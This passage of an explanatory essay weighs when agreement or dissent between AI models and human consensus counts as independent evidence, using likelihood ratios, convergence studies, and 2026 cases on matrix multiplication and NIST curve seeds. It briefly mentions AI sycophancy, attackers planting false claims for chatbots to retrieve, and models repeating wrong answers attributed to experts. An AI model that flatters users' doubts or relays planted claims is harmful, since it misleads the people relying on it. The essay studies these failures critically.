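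A model's training may affect which mistakes it makes more than its architecture does. Goel and colleagues compared two versions of Falcon3, one using the standard transformer design and the other a design called Mamba, which processes text differently. Before instruction tuning, the two versions were more similar to each other than the transformer version was to transformers from other developers. The comparison covers only one family of models, however. Spiro lists overlapping text, human ratings and similar architectures as possible reasons for the correlated forecasts described earlier, but does not separate their effects.

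In the study of grid puzzles by LeGris and colleagues, the models' success rates were more closely related to each other than to people's, so some puzzles must be hard for models in particular rather than for everyone. Shared training could explain this, as could a limitation of all language models, such as difficulty with visual patterns presented as text.

### Are models converging on one picture of the world?

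Models might also agree because they are all learning about the same reality. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if they learned from different kinds of data. For example, a model that learned only from photographs and one that learned only from text would both come to represent a cat as more like a dog than like a lorry.

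*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes the original test of the hypothesis, which used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the researchers found the ten other pictures that an image model represented as most similar to it. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. The overlap was larger for better language models, as the hypothesis predicts.

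Gröger and colleagues showed that some other measures of similarity can rise by chance in larger models, which have longer lists of numbers and more layers to compare. They estimated this effect by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. After they corrected for it, measures that compare the overall arrangement of representations correlated much less with language ability. For one such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. The researchers concluded that models are converging on which things are similar to each other, but not on how similar they are.

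Even this overlap may be fairly crude. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a much larger collection. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when the collection had 1,024 pairs, but less than 1% when it had 15 million. In a small collection, both models might match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the image model might match it with a car seen from the same angle, and the language model with a caption about the same make. They also found that, among recent language models, the more capable ones no longer overlapped more with image models. They concluded that image and language models agree on broad categories but not on finer details.

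Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues' measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the studies reached different conclusions partly because some used stricter tests than others. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so agreeing on ten neighbours is harder in the larger collection. Shi and colleagues also show that correcting for chance can remove or reverse a trend, which leaves open whether representations are converging overall. However, Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of image models, or pairs of language models, continued to agree as the collection grew. Models can therefore pass the harder test,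 and the difference between pictures and text still seems to matter.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives a good reason not to treat similar representations as a sign of truth. It compared 14 language models on 800 problems. The average similarity of their representations (measured by CKA) was 0.90 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.83 on problems that at least ten solved. The overlap between nearest neighbours, the kind of measure that held up in Gröger and colleagues' test, was also higher on the hard problems, at 64.5% compared with 58.4%. If models became alike mainly by representing reality correctly, we would expect the opposite. Mathematics did show the opposite pattern, with CKA scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, which Usama and Chang suggest is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. However, untrained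 models with random weights had higher CKA scores than trained models did, so some of the similarity may come from the models' design instead of from anything they learned.

### Why the truth does not explain shared mistakes

Suppose two models have learned a lot of medicine from separate sources. If a patient has asthma, we should expect both models to diagnose it, because the facts support that diagnosis. If the patient has another illness and both models still diagnose asthma, their agreement must have another cause, such as misleading symptoms, a popular misconception or a mistake in a textbook.

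A more modest version of the hypothesis could explain some shared mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that models may converge on the structure that generates their observations, rather than on reality as a whole. A language model's observations are mostly things people wrote. If most people who write about an illness are wrong about it, a model can predict their text better by learning their mistake. Two models could then converge on the same falsehood because both learned accurately from their data. Their agreement would be an effect of shared training, and it would become more reliable only if the data improved.

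If an answer key is wrong, two models that agree because both found the right answer will appear to share an error. As models improve, such cases should make up a growing share of their recorded errors, so researchers need to check the key before concluding that strong models have the same blind spots.

The likelihood ratio separates the effect of truth from the effect of shared mistakes. Suppose one model says that a patient has asthma, and a second model agrees in 80% of cases when the first is right and 20% when it is wrong. The second model's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 20%, or 4. If better medical knowledge raises the 80% to 95% but the second model still repeats 20% of the first one's mistakes, the ratio rises only to 4.75. If the second model instead repeats only 10% of those mistakes, the ratio rises from 4 to 8, even if it still agrees in only 80% of cases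 when the first is right.

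## What does it show when an AI disagrees with human consensus?

Agreement from the chatbot that copies the doctor half the time raised the probability of asthma only from 80% to 86%, but disagreement lowers it from 80% to 50%. The chatbot can disagree only when it judges for itself. If the doctor is right, it disagrees only by making a mistake, so the probability of disagreement is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the doctor is wrong, it disagrees by judging correctly, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Disagreement is therefore four times as likely when the doctor is wrong, which reduces the odds of asthma from 4:1 to 1:1.

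A chatbot that always judged for itself would disagree with 20% of correct diagnoses and 80% of mistaken ones. That ratio is also four to one, so its disagreement would also lower the probability that the doctor is right to 50%. Copying halves how often the chatbot disagrees, from 32% of diagnoses to 16%, but it halves the rate for correct and mistaken diagnoses alike, so the ratio stays the same. This suggests that we should discount an AI's agreement with people but give full weight to its disagreement, because an AI that disagrees was not copying them.

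### Dissent without judgement

This argument assumes that the chatbot judges the case with its usual skill whenever it isn't copying the doctor. Suppose instead that it answers at random for one patient in ten. For the other nine, it either copies the doctor or judges for itself with 80% accuracy.

| Copies the doctor | Judges for itself | Answers at random | Disagrees with a correct doctor | Disagrees with a mistaken doctor | Probability of asthma after it disagrees |
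|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 90% | 10% | 23% | 77% | 54% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 13% | 37% | 58% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 13% | 68% |
| 90% | never | 10% | 5% | 5% | 80% |

As the chatbot copies more, it disagrees less often, and a larger share of its disagreements are random. In the last row, every disagreement is random, as with the student who copied his classmate unless he rolled a six. So a heavy copier's disagreement is as informative as an independent source's only if the copier makes almost no random errors.

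An AI may also disagree with human consensus because it misread the question. If a doctor's notes say that a patient "denies chest pain" and a chatbot misses the word "denies", it may reject the doctor's diagnosis for a reason that has nothing to do with the patient. Asking again won't help if the chatbot misreads the sentence the same way every time.

Training can also make a model disagree out of habit, which may be why many newer models in Parikh's tests agreed less often when the user added "right?". Some habits push in only one direction, and disagreement that goes against such a habit is stronger evidence than disagreement that follows it. Suppose a cautious chatbot recommends urgent tests for 90% of dangerous moles and 40% of harmless ones. If a doctor thinks a mole is harmless and the chatbot recommends tests, the likelihood ratio in favour of danger is 0.9/0.4, or about 2. If a doctor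 thinks a mole is dangerous and the chatbot doesn't recommend tests, the ratio in favour of the mole being harmless is 0.6/0.1, or 6.

An AI that disagrees with the consensus may be copying someone else. If its user has expressed doubts about the consensus, the dissent could be sycophancy. The AI may also be repeating an old guideline, or a web page by a lone critic whose argument specialists have already answered.

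### How often is the dissent right?

The value of an AI's dissent depends on how much more often it departs from the consensus when the consensus is wrong than when it is right:

P(AI departs from consensus | consensus is wrong) / P(AI departs from consensus | consensus is right)

We divide the odds that the consensus is right by this ratio to find out how far to trust it after the AI has dissented. A ratio of 4 reduced confidence in the doctor from 80% to 50%, but it would reduce confidence in a stronger consensus from 99% to only 96%.

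The ratio's denominator, the rate at which the AI disagrees with correct consensuses, matters most when the consensus is strong. If an AI disagrees with 5% of correct consensuses, its ratio is at most 20, even if it disagrees with every mistaken one. Its disagreement could then never reduce 99% confidence in the consensus below 83%.

Evidence that the consensus is wrong is also not the same as evidence that the AI is right, because both can be wrong. In the earlier example with five equally likely illnesses, if the doctor diagnoses asthma and a chatbot that judges for itself diagnoses bronchitis, each has a 46% chance of being right, and there is a 9% chance that the patient has something else.

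Zöller and colleagues compared doctors with language models. Their figures imply that when only one of the two, a doctor or the most accurate model, listed the right diagnosis, it was the model roughly 70% of the time. But one doctor's opinion is not a consensus, and the model was more accurate than most of the doctors.

The results are much less favourable to the models when they disagree with a crowd of forecasters, which is closer to a consensus. Suppose a crowd gives an event a 70% chance, and all four of the models that Tiwari and colleagues tested give it 60%. The weights in that study imply a best estimate of 68% for questions with the fewest participants and 69.7% for those with the most. So even when all four models disagree with a large crowd in the same direction, their forecasts should barely change the estimate. The stronger system that Alur and colleagues tested did better,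 but a ten-point disagreement between it and the market price should still move the estimate by only about three points.

Models sometimes jointly reject an answer that most people accept. All nine of Kohli's judges did so on 29 questions about pairs of sentences, but we can't tell how many of these rejections were mistakes, because the test counted any departure from the most common human answer as an error. To measure how often models are right when they disagree with the consensus, researchers need correct answers established independently of it, and enough cases in which the consensus was wrong.

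Several dissenting models may also share a mistake. Suppose the first chatbot's dissent has reduced the probability of asthma to 50%, and a second chatbot agrees with the dissent in 80% of the cases where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. The second chatbot's agreement then lowers the probability only to 43%. If the second chatbot had been independent and right 80% of the time, its agreement would have lowered the probability to 20%.

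### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In two cases from late 2026, an AI's result went against what informed people expected, and other people had a way to check it.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, and mathematicians have long wanted to know the smallest power of n that any method can approach. This power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, and it is at least 2 because the answer contains n² numbers. Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81 in 1969, and later work had lowered the figure to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

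Most experts thought the true answer was 2, according to the science news site IFLScience, but they had no proof. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions on the question "boil down to a sense of how the world should be". The experts had also all watched the same figure fall for decades. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests, much like agreement among a thousand people who all read the same breathing test.

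OpenAI's models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by at least about 4.8, compared with about 4 if the exponent were 2. One of the proof's two parts, which OpenAI published in October, shows that the exponent is at most 9/4. Rafael Pass then proved this bound independently, and three other mathematicians extended it to every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). Shpilka (2026) explained the argument for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

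None of this contradicted the experts, because an exponent of at most 9/4 could still have been 2. The contradiction came on 24 November, in a 111-page paper proving that the exponent is also at least 9/4. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem limits how small these networks can be, so no such method exists.

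The proofs by Pass and others support only the upper limit. The evidence for the lower limit is a formal proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Maier explains that the formal statement is short enough for people to read and check that it expresses the intended claim. The statement covers methods that add, subtract and multiply but do not divide. Excluding division makes little difference, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot lower the exponent over infinite fields.

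Without a formal proof, it would have been reasonable to doubt the result. In October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry from the same collection because of a sign error, and none of them had a formal version. If a model had simply asserted that the exponent was 9/4, experts would have had little reason to change their minds.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

The second case concerns digital signatures, which prove that a message or a piece of software comes from the right sender. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations on which many such signatures now depend. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a starting number, called a seed, for each curve without explaining where it came from. A hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turned each seed into part of the curve's equation. Some people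 suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until one gave a curve it could break. They had some reason to suspect this, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

The accepted story came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had provided the seeds. When the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked about them in 2014, Solinas replied that he had made them by hashing a humorous English sentence he could no longer remember. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his guess that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and his statement that a colleague wrote the code and had forgotten the details too. Many people repeated this story, but it rested almost entirely on Solinas's memory of events 17 years earlier.

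Owen (2026) reports in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that searchers, including some Anthropic employees, tried to guess the sentence and failed. An internal version of Claude tried the random number generators programmers commonly used in the 1990s. In some of the seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 times. One standard generator produces numbers of only 31 bits, which would explain the pattern. For the other seeds, Claude reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock.

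Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that the employee who posed the problem did not mention the theory about a sentence. This may have helped, although Claude had probably encountered the theory in its training text. Anyone can check the answer by running the generator, so nobody needs to settle how independent Claude was of the theory. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes running the generator with a program he wrote himself. If it starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate it produces is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

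A coincidence is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so a search that allows 8,000 candidates for each second would cover about 500 billion numbers. A seed is one of 2¹⁶⁰ possible numbers, so the chance that any candidate would match a given seed by luck is less than one in 10³⁶. Even if Claude had tried a million different generators, the chance would be less than one in 10³⁰. The pattern of zeros was much weaker evidence, because someone who looks for enough patterns will eventually find one with odds of one in 5,810.

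The discovery contradicted the accepted story about the seeds but supported the trust that, according to Anthropic, most researchers already had in the curves. Valsorda explains that the most detailed theory of how the NSA could have planted a weakness required about 2⁷⁰ (roughly 10²¹) possible seeds. Even if the agency could have used any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion. The NSA published only about half of the suitable seeds the generator produced, and nobody knows why it skipped the rest.

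The reproduced computation shows where the seeds came from, but not whether the curves are secure. In October, Valsorda wrote that he would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, a rival design by Bernstein. On 2 December, he inferred from a new NSA warning that P-256 and Curve25519 are both probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Since the weakness would also affect Bernstein's design, the NSA's choice of seeds is unlikely to be the cause.

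### Why a check can replace independence

A successful check has a likelihood ratio of its own:

P(check succeeds | claim is true) / P(check succeeds | claim is false)

If the check is strict enough, the second probability is close to zero, whether the claim came from an independent thinker, a copier or a random number generator. Someone who knows that the check succeeded then learns almost nothing more from knowing what the finder believed.

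Weaker checks only partly make up for a lack of independence. Suppose a consensus is 90% likely to be right, an AI disagrees with it, and one of the two must be right. The table gives the probability that the consensus is right after each kind of check has favoured the AI. The third column assumes that the AI disagrees with mistaken consensuses four times as often as with correct ones. The last column assumes that it disagrees with both equally often, so its disagreement alone is no evidence that the consensus is wrong.

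| Check that favours the AI | Likelihood ratio of the check | Consensus right, if the dissent is informative | Consensus right, if the dissent is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 69% | 90% |
| a reader finds its argument convincing | 2 | 53% | 82% |
| a document in an archive supports it | 20 | 10% | 31% |
| a proof checker accepts its proof | 100,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The ratios are only illustrations. A reader's check would have a ratio of 2 if the reader accepted 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. Why the AI dissented still matters a great deal with a check that weak, but it hardly matters with a proof checker.

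However, the check must not be prone to the same mistakes as the AI. If a second language model approves the first one's argument, it may have missed the same error, so its approval may not be independent evidence. Lean avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules and is not trained on human opinion. People still have to read the statement Lean checked to make sure it is the one they meant to prove.

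These two cases don't tell us how often an AI's dissent is right. They became well known because the AI succeeded, so they leave out the times when models rejected a correct view. They also come from subjects where answers can be checked unusually well, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers. A model's record in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its dissent is in subjects where people had to judge its answers during training.

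### History, policy and ethics

Few historical questions can be checked as exactly as the origin of the seeds. If an AI disputes the accepted cause of a war, historians can look up the letters it cites and confirm their dates and wording. This would expose an invented letter, but it would not show whether a real one mattered more than the evidence on the other side. On that question, historians still need to know whether the AI has weighed the evidence or is repeating an older school of thought.

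People can check more of a policy question, but often too late. Suppose economists expect a subsidy to create jobs and an AI disagrees. Analysts can recompute the cost and compare similar subsidies elsewhere. A few years later they can count the jobs, but they can't observe what would have happened without the subsidy. If the AI has made many such forecasts, people can use its record to decide how much weight to give it against the economists. That record covers only the effects of policies, so it gives no reason to defer to the AI about whether more jobs are worth higher taxes.

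Philosophers disagree about whether ethical questions have right answers. If they don't, the likelihood ratio is meaningless, and even if they do, there is no agreed list of answers for measuring how often a model departs from a correct moral consensus. One could train a model only on texts written before a major change in moral opinion, such as the rejection of slavery, and test whether it disagrees with the views of that time on the questions where opinion later changed. But this test would assume that the later consensus is right.

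A model's disagreement with the public on moral questions is also especially likely to be a habit learned in training. Developers and raters decide which moral answers to reward, so the model may be agreeing with that much smaller group.

For questions like these, the AI's reasons are more useful than its verdict. People who hold the consensus view are often the best judges of whether an objection is new to them. If they answered it convincingly decades ago, the AI's dissent gives them no reason to change their minds, but if they have no answer, the objection counts against their view, whether the AI thought of it or found it in a forgotten book.

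## Where is the same evidence counted twice?

We can avoid double counting by tracing each verdict back to the separate observations, texts or judgements it rests on, and counting each of those only once.

Suppose a web page states that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and pages like it are right 80% of the time. Two chatbots answer from this page. The user then consults an expert, who asks one of the chatbots and passes on its answer. A user who started from even odds and treated the three verdicts as independent would multiply the odds by 4 for each one and become more than 98% confident. But all three verdicts come from the same page, so the user should be 80% confident, as if they had just read the page.

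The table shows how much three matching verdicts are worth if each root is right 80% of the time and the roots are independent of each other.

| Where the three verdicts come from | Roots | Confidence they justify |
|---|---|---|
| both chatbots relay one page, and the expert relays a chatbot | 1 | 80% |
| the chatbots relay two unrelated pages, and the expert relays a chatbot | 2 | 94% |
| the chatbots relay two unrelated pages, and the expert studies the evidence separately | 3 | 98% |

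Double counting also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the page's author withdraws the claim because of a mix-up in the data, the user should go back to even odds. A user who thought they had three independent verdicts would discard only one and remain 94% confident.

A verdict can rest on more than one piece of evidence. If a chatbot chose the page because it seemed reliable, that choice is itself a small piece of evidence, like the nurse's choice of which doctor to trust.

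### People who ask an AI first

A patient who asks a chatbot and then a doctor can be less sure than before that the two opinions are independent. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports the association's own survey, in which 81% of physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Much of this use has little to do with diagnosis. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* reports from the same survey that only 17% of physicians used AI to help with diagnosis, while 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care.

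Two doctors may also consult the same AI. OpenEvidence, a medical AI platform, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. If that is right, both doctors in a randomly chosen pair would be daily users about 16% of the time. When they agree about a treatment, they might both be relying on the same AI summary.

A doctor who has seen an AI's answer can still add evidence by catching its mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the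 figures were 82% and 46%.

If radiologists who made a mistake after a wrong suggestion always did so by repeating it, the inexperienced ones agreed with 80% of both the right and the wrong suggestions. Their agreement therefore gave no evidence that a suggestion was right. The very experienced radiologists agreed with 82% of the right suggestions and 54% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The true ratios may be somewhat higher, because some mistaken ratings may have differed from the suggestion.

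However, people do not always copy an AI they consult. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures on 10 datasets covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. In one, people saw an AI's advice before deciding. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person, also without advice, settled any disagreement. Judging separately produced more accurate decisions in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Some of this gain may come from the second person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

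People who saw the AI's advice often trusted themselves too much. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In the other procedure, where a second person judged separately, that person sided with the AI in such cases 71% of the time. But judging separately did not prevent shared mistakes, since the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time when it was wrong and the first person was right.

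Scientific conferences ask several reviewers to read each paper because one may notice a problem that another misses. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A detector had classified 21% of them as AI-generated. When the researchers had AI agents review 60 of the papers, the agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores.

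Reviewers' criticisms have also become more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The share of problems in the shorter of two lists that also appeared in the other rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12, although reviews raised about as many problems as before.

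AI use probably explains part of this change. In the same two years, two reviews flagged by a detector as LLM-written overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having a model polish the language of older human reviews raised their overlap by only 0.5 points, so a shared writing style explains little of the difference. But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because the detector missed some AI use. Gusev did not check which criticisms were correct, so it is unclear from this study whether reviewers now share more mistakes. Still, the results suggest that an editor who sees the same objection in three reviews should consider whether it came from one model.

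Banning AI does not guarantee that reviews come from separate sources. In 2026 ICML, another machine-learning conference, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a rule that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. Under the looser rule, 36.5% reported a use that it did not allow. Papers' average scores were almost identical under the two rules, at 3.31 and 3.32. That is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't show that the reviews were independent, because reviewers can become more likely to make the same mistakes without the average score changing.

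Similarly, a researcher who compares a chatbot with "human" answers from a paid survey could partly be comparing AI with AI, because some participants may have used AI to answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as copying the questions and pasting in long answers. They suspected AI use by 8% of the 50 participants recruited through Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 recruited through Mechanical Turk. The suspected answers were also more similar to each other in meaning than the rest. Some of the suspected answers may have come from people with several accounts, since 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses.

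Spiro compares people who consult the same few AI models to financial institutions that use the same risk models and appear diversified until they fail together. However, Spiro's own study found no clear movement of forecasters towards AI.

### Different links can lead to one source

AI search tools cite the web pages they use, so a user can partly trace where their answers come from. Two tools seldom seem to cite the same page. For *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) put 15 questions about marketing software to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on the same day. When two tools answered the same question, they cited no page in common 84.9% of the time and no website in common 60.3% of the time. The sample is small and covers one commercial subject, and Tannenbaum works for a company in that business.

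Other comparisons also found little overlap. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared the sources in Google's ordinary results with those in the AI summaries shown above them. On average, only 18% of the sources in either list appeared in both. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) asked four AI tools 1,000 questions, such as which smartphones are most reliable. The websites they cited overlapped with Google's results by 4% to 15%. For obscure subjects, however, the AI tools relied on a small set of shared sources.

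Two answers can cite different links and still have the same root, as when two news sites have rewritten the same press release. Wikipedia creates the same problem because its articles summarize other sources. If one chatbot cites a Wikipedia article and another cites the newspaper story behind it, their answers share a root. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of five AI search systems in which Wikipedia was the most-cited website.

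In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) collected the citations in four chatbots' answers to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. 25 websites received 23.8% of all citations, and Wikipedia again received the most. Most of the other websites received only one or two. To find out how many original sources these pages rely on, a user has to check where each page got its claim.

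### Planted claims and recycled answers

Someone can exploit this by putting one claim on many pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that publish AI-written lists of the best products and rank their own first, and they cite research on attackers who plant false information for chatbots to retrieve. Their audit did not measure how often several chatbots repeat the same planted claim.

Such a list isn't evidence that the product is good. A company would put its own product first whether or not it was the best, so the list has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio is still 1 if five chatbots repeat the list without checking it, even if each cites a different copy. Planting a claim is probably easiest on obscure subjects, where few other pages contradict it.

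A chatbot's answer can also become a web page that other chatbots later use. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector on the cited pages whose text they could retrieve, and it classed about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed about three in ten articles from websites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-written. *User First Intelligence* also describes a study of questions that affect people's health or money. In that study, Google's AI summaries cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers allowed for how highly the pages ranked.

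These figures cover only citations, but developers also train models on web pages. Suppose a chatbot makes up a side effect of a drug, a health blog publishes it, and a second chatbot trained on the blog repeats it. Someone who consults both chatbots and the blog gets three verdicts that all come from the same error. If developers also train the first chatbot's next version on the blog, its answers may confirm the original mistake. A page's date can help, because a claim published before chatbots became popular in late 2022 is unlikely to have come from one.

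### Models that see each other's answers

Models that start with separate evidence can lose some of their independence if they see other answers before replying. In *Who Do LLMs Trust? Human Experts Matter More Than Other LLMs*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) posed 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three tests to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The prompt stated that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. Bajaj and Tiganj randomly made this answer right half the time, so it contained no information.

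| Test | Wrong when answering alone (range across models) | Repeated a wrong answer from nine language models | Repeated a wrong answer from nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading comprehension | 10% to 12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| multi-step reasoning | 4% to 11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| moral judgement | 13% to 38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

On the reading questions, a model answering alone was right about 89% of the time, which gives its verdict a likelihood ratio of about 8. After seeing that nine experts agreed, the models repeated 36.5% of the experts' wrong answers. Their agreement therefore had a ratio of at most 1/0.365, or 2.7, which it would reach only if they accepted every right answer. When they saw nine other models' answers instead, the ratio was at most 6.3, so the word "experts" weakened the evidence more than the agreement of nine other models did.

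Bajaj and Tiganj also showed the models conflicting answers from one human and one language model. The models seldom changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved towards the human's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the human was an expert, depending on the test, and 28% to 40% of the time if the human was a friend.

This preference for experts may not hold for every model or task. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but chose the algorithm more often when they had to bet on one of the two. Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts also gave answers without reasons. Models that see each other's reasons might catch more mistakes, or they might persuade each other to accept more of them.

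Some products avoid this kind of influence by sending the same question to several models in parallel. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes one of them, TeamAI, which displays the models' answers side by side. Such a display shows whether the answers match, but it can't by itself show whether they have a common source.

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to such panels. They asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, and then showed them advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time. Three AIs improved people's accuracy more than one did, but five were no better than three. People relied too heavily on the AIs when most of them agreed, though less so when a single AI dissented. The AIs were simple prediction programs that had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was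 probably weaker evidence than it looked. A product could tell users how often its models have been right when they agreed, as well as how many agree now.

### Reasons the AI has already weighed

Users can also count their own reasons twice. Suppose a patient wheezes at night, which is three times as common in people with asthma as in others with similar symptoms. A breathing test also points to asthma, with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, together they raise the probability of asthma from 50% to 92%. If the AI knew about both and answered 92%, a patient who then counted the wheezing again would wrongly arrive at 97%.

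A patient can also make the opposite mistake. If the AI were given only the test result, it would answer 80%, and a patient who assumed that figure already reflected the wheezing would be too doubtful.

| What the AI knew | AI's answer | If the patient adopts it | If the patient adds the wheezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the test and the wheezing | 92% | 92% (correct) | 97% (too high) |
| only the test | 80% | 80% (too low) | 92% (correct) |

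The last two columns correspond to preemptionism and the total-evidence view, two views of expert authority that Lange (2025) compares in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Under preemptionism, a reliable authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, while under the total-evidence view it is one more reason to weigh alongside them. Linda Zagzebski defended preemptionism for human authorities, and Lange considers whether it should apply to AI systems that outperform people in some field.

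The main argument for replacement is that if an authority is right more often than its user, mixing in the user's own judgement seems likely to make the result less accurate. Replacement also prevents the user from counting their own reasons twice.

But the argument from track records does not work in general, because combining a less accurate source with a more accurate one can give better results than the more accurate one alone if their errors differ enough, as in the earlier example of the estate agent and the AI. Lange objects that an authority may not have considered everything its user knows. He worries about this more with AI, because its reasoning is hard to inspect and its success may lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons.

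The total-evidence view keeps reasons that the AI lacked, but someone who applies it carelessly will count the others twice. Lange's version largely avoids this. A user should normally defer to an AI with proven reliability in the relevant field, but should withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or makes recurring errors.
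- An equally reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The last condition gives the right result in both rows of the table. The patient should accept 92% if the AI knew about the wheezing, and otherwise adjust the AI's answer to account for it. When none of the four conditions applies, Lange's view leads to the same conclusion as replacement.

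People who weigh advice badly may still do better to adopt the AI's answer every time. In some of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who saw the AI's advice were less accurate than the AI alone. Lange's conditions also don't determine how much weight to give a reason that the AI missed.

Lange suggests that a user with such a reason could give it to the AI and ask for an updated assessment. The patient should report the wheezing without suggesting a diagnosis. If the AI's answer rises from 80% to 92%, it has counted the wheezing and the patient should not add it again. If the answer stays at 80%, the AI may have overlooked the wheezing or had a good reason to treat it as irrelevant, so the patient should ask why before adding anything.

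## How can independence be tested and dependent verdicts combined?

A user can follow the links a chatbot cites but can't see what it learned in training. Researchers can train a model on text that leaves out a consensus view, then test whether the model reaches that view anyway.

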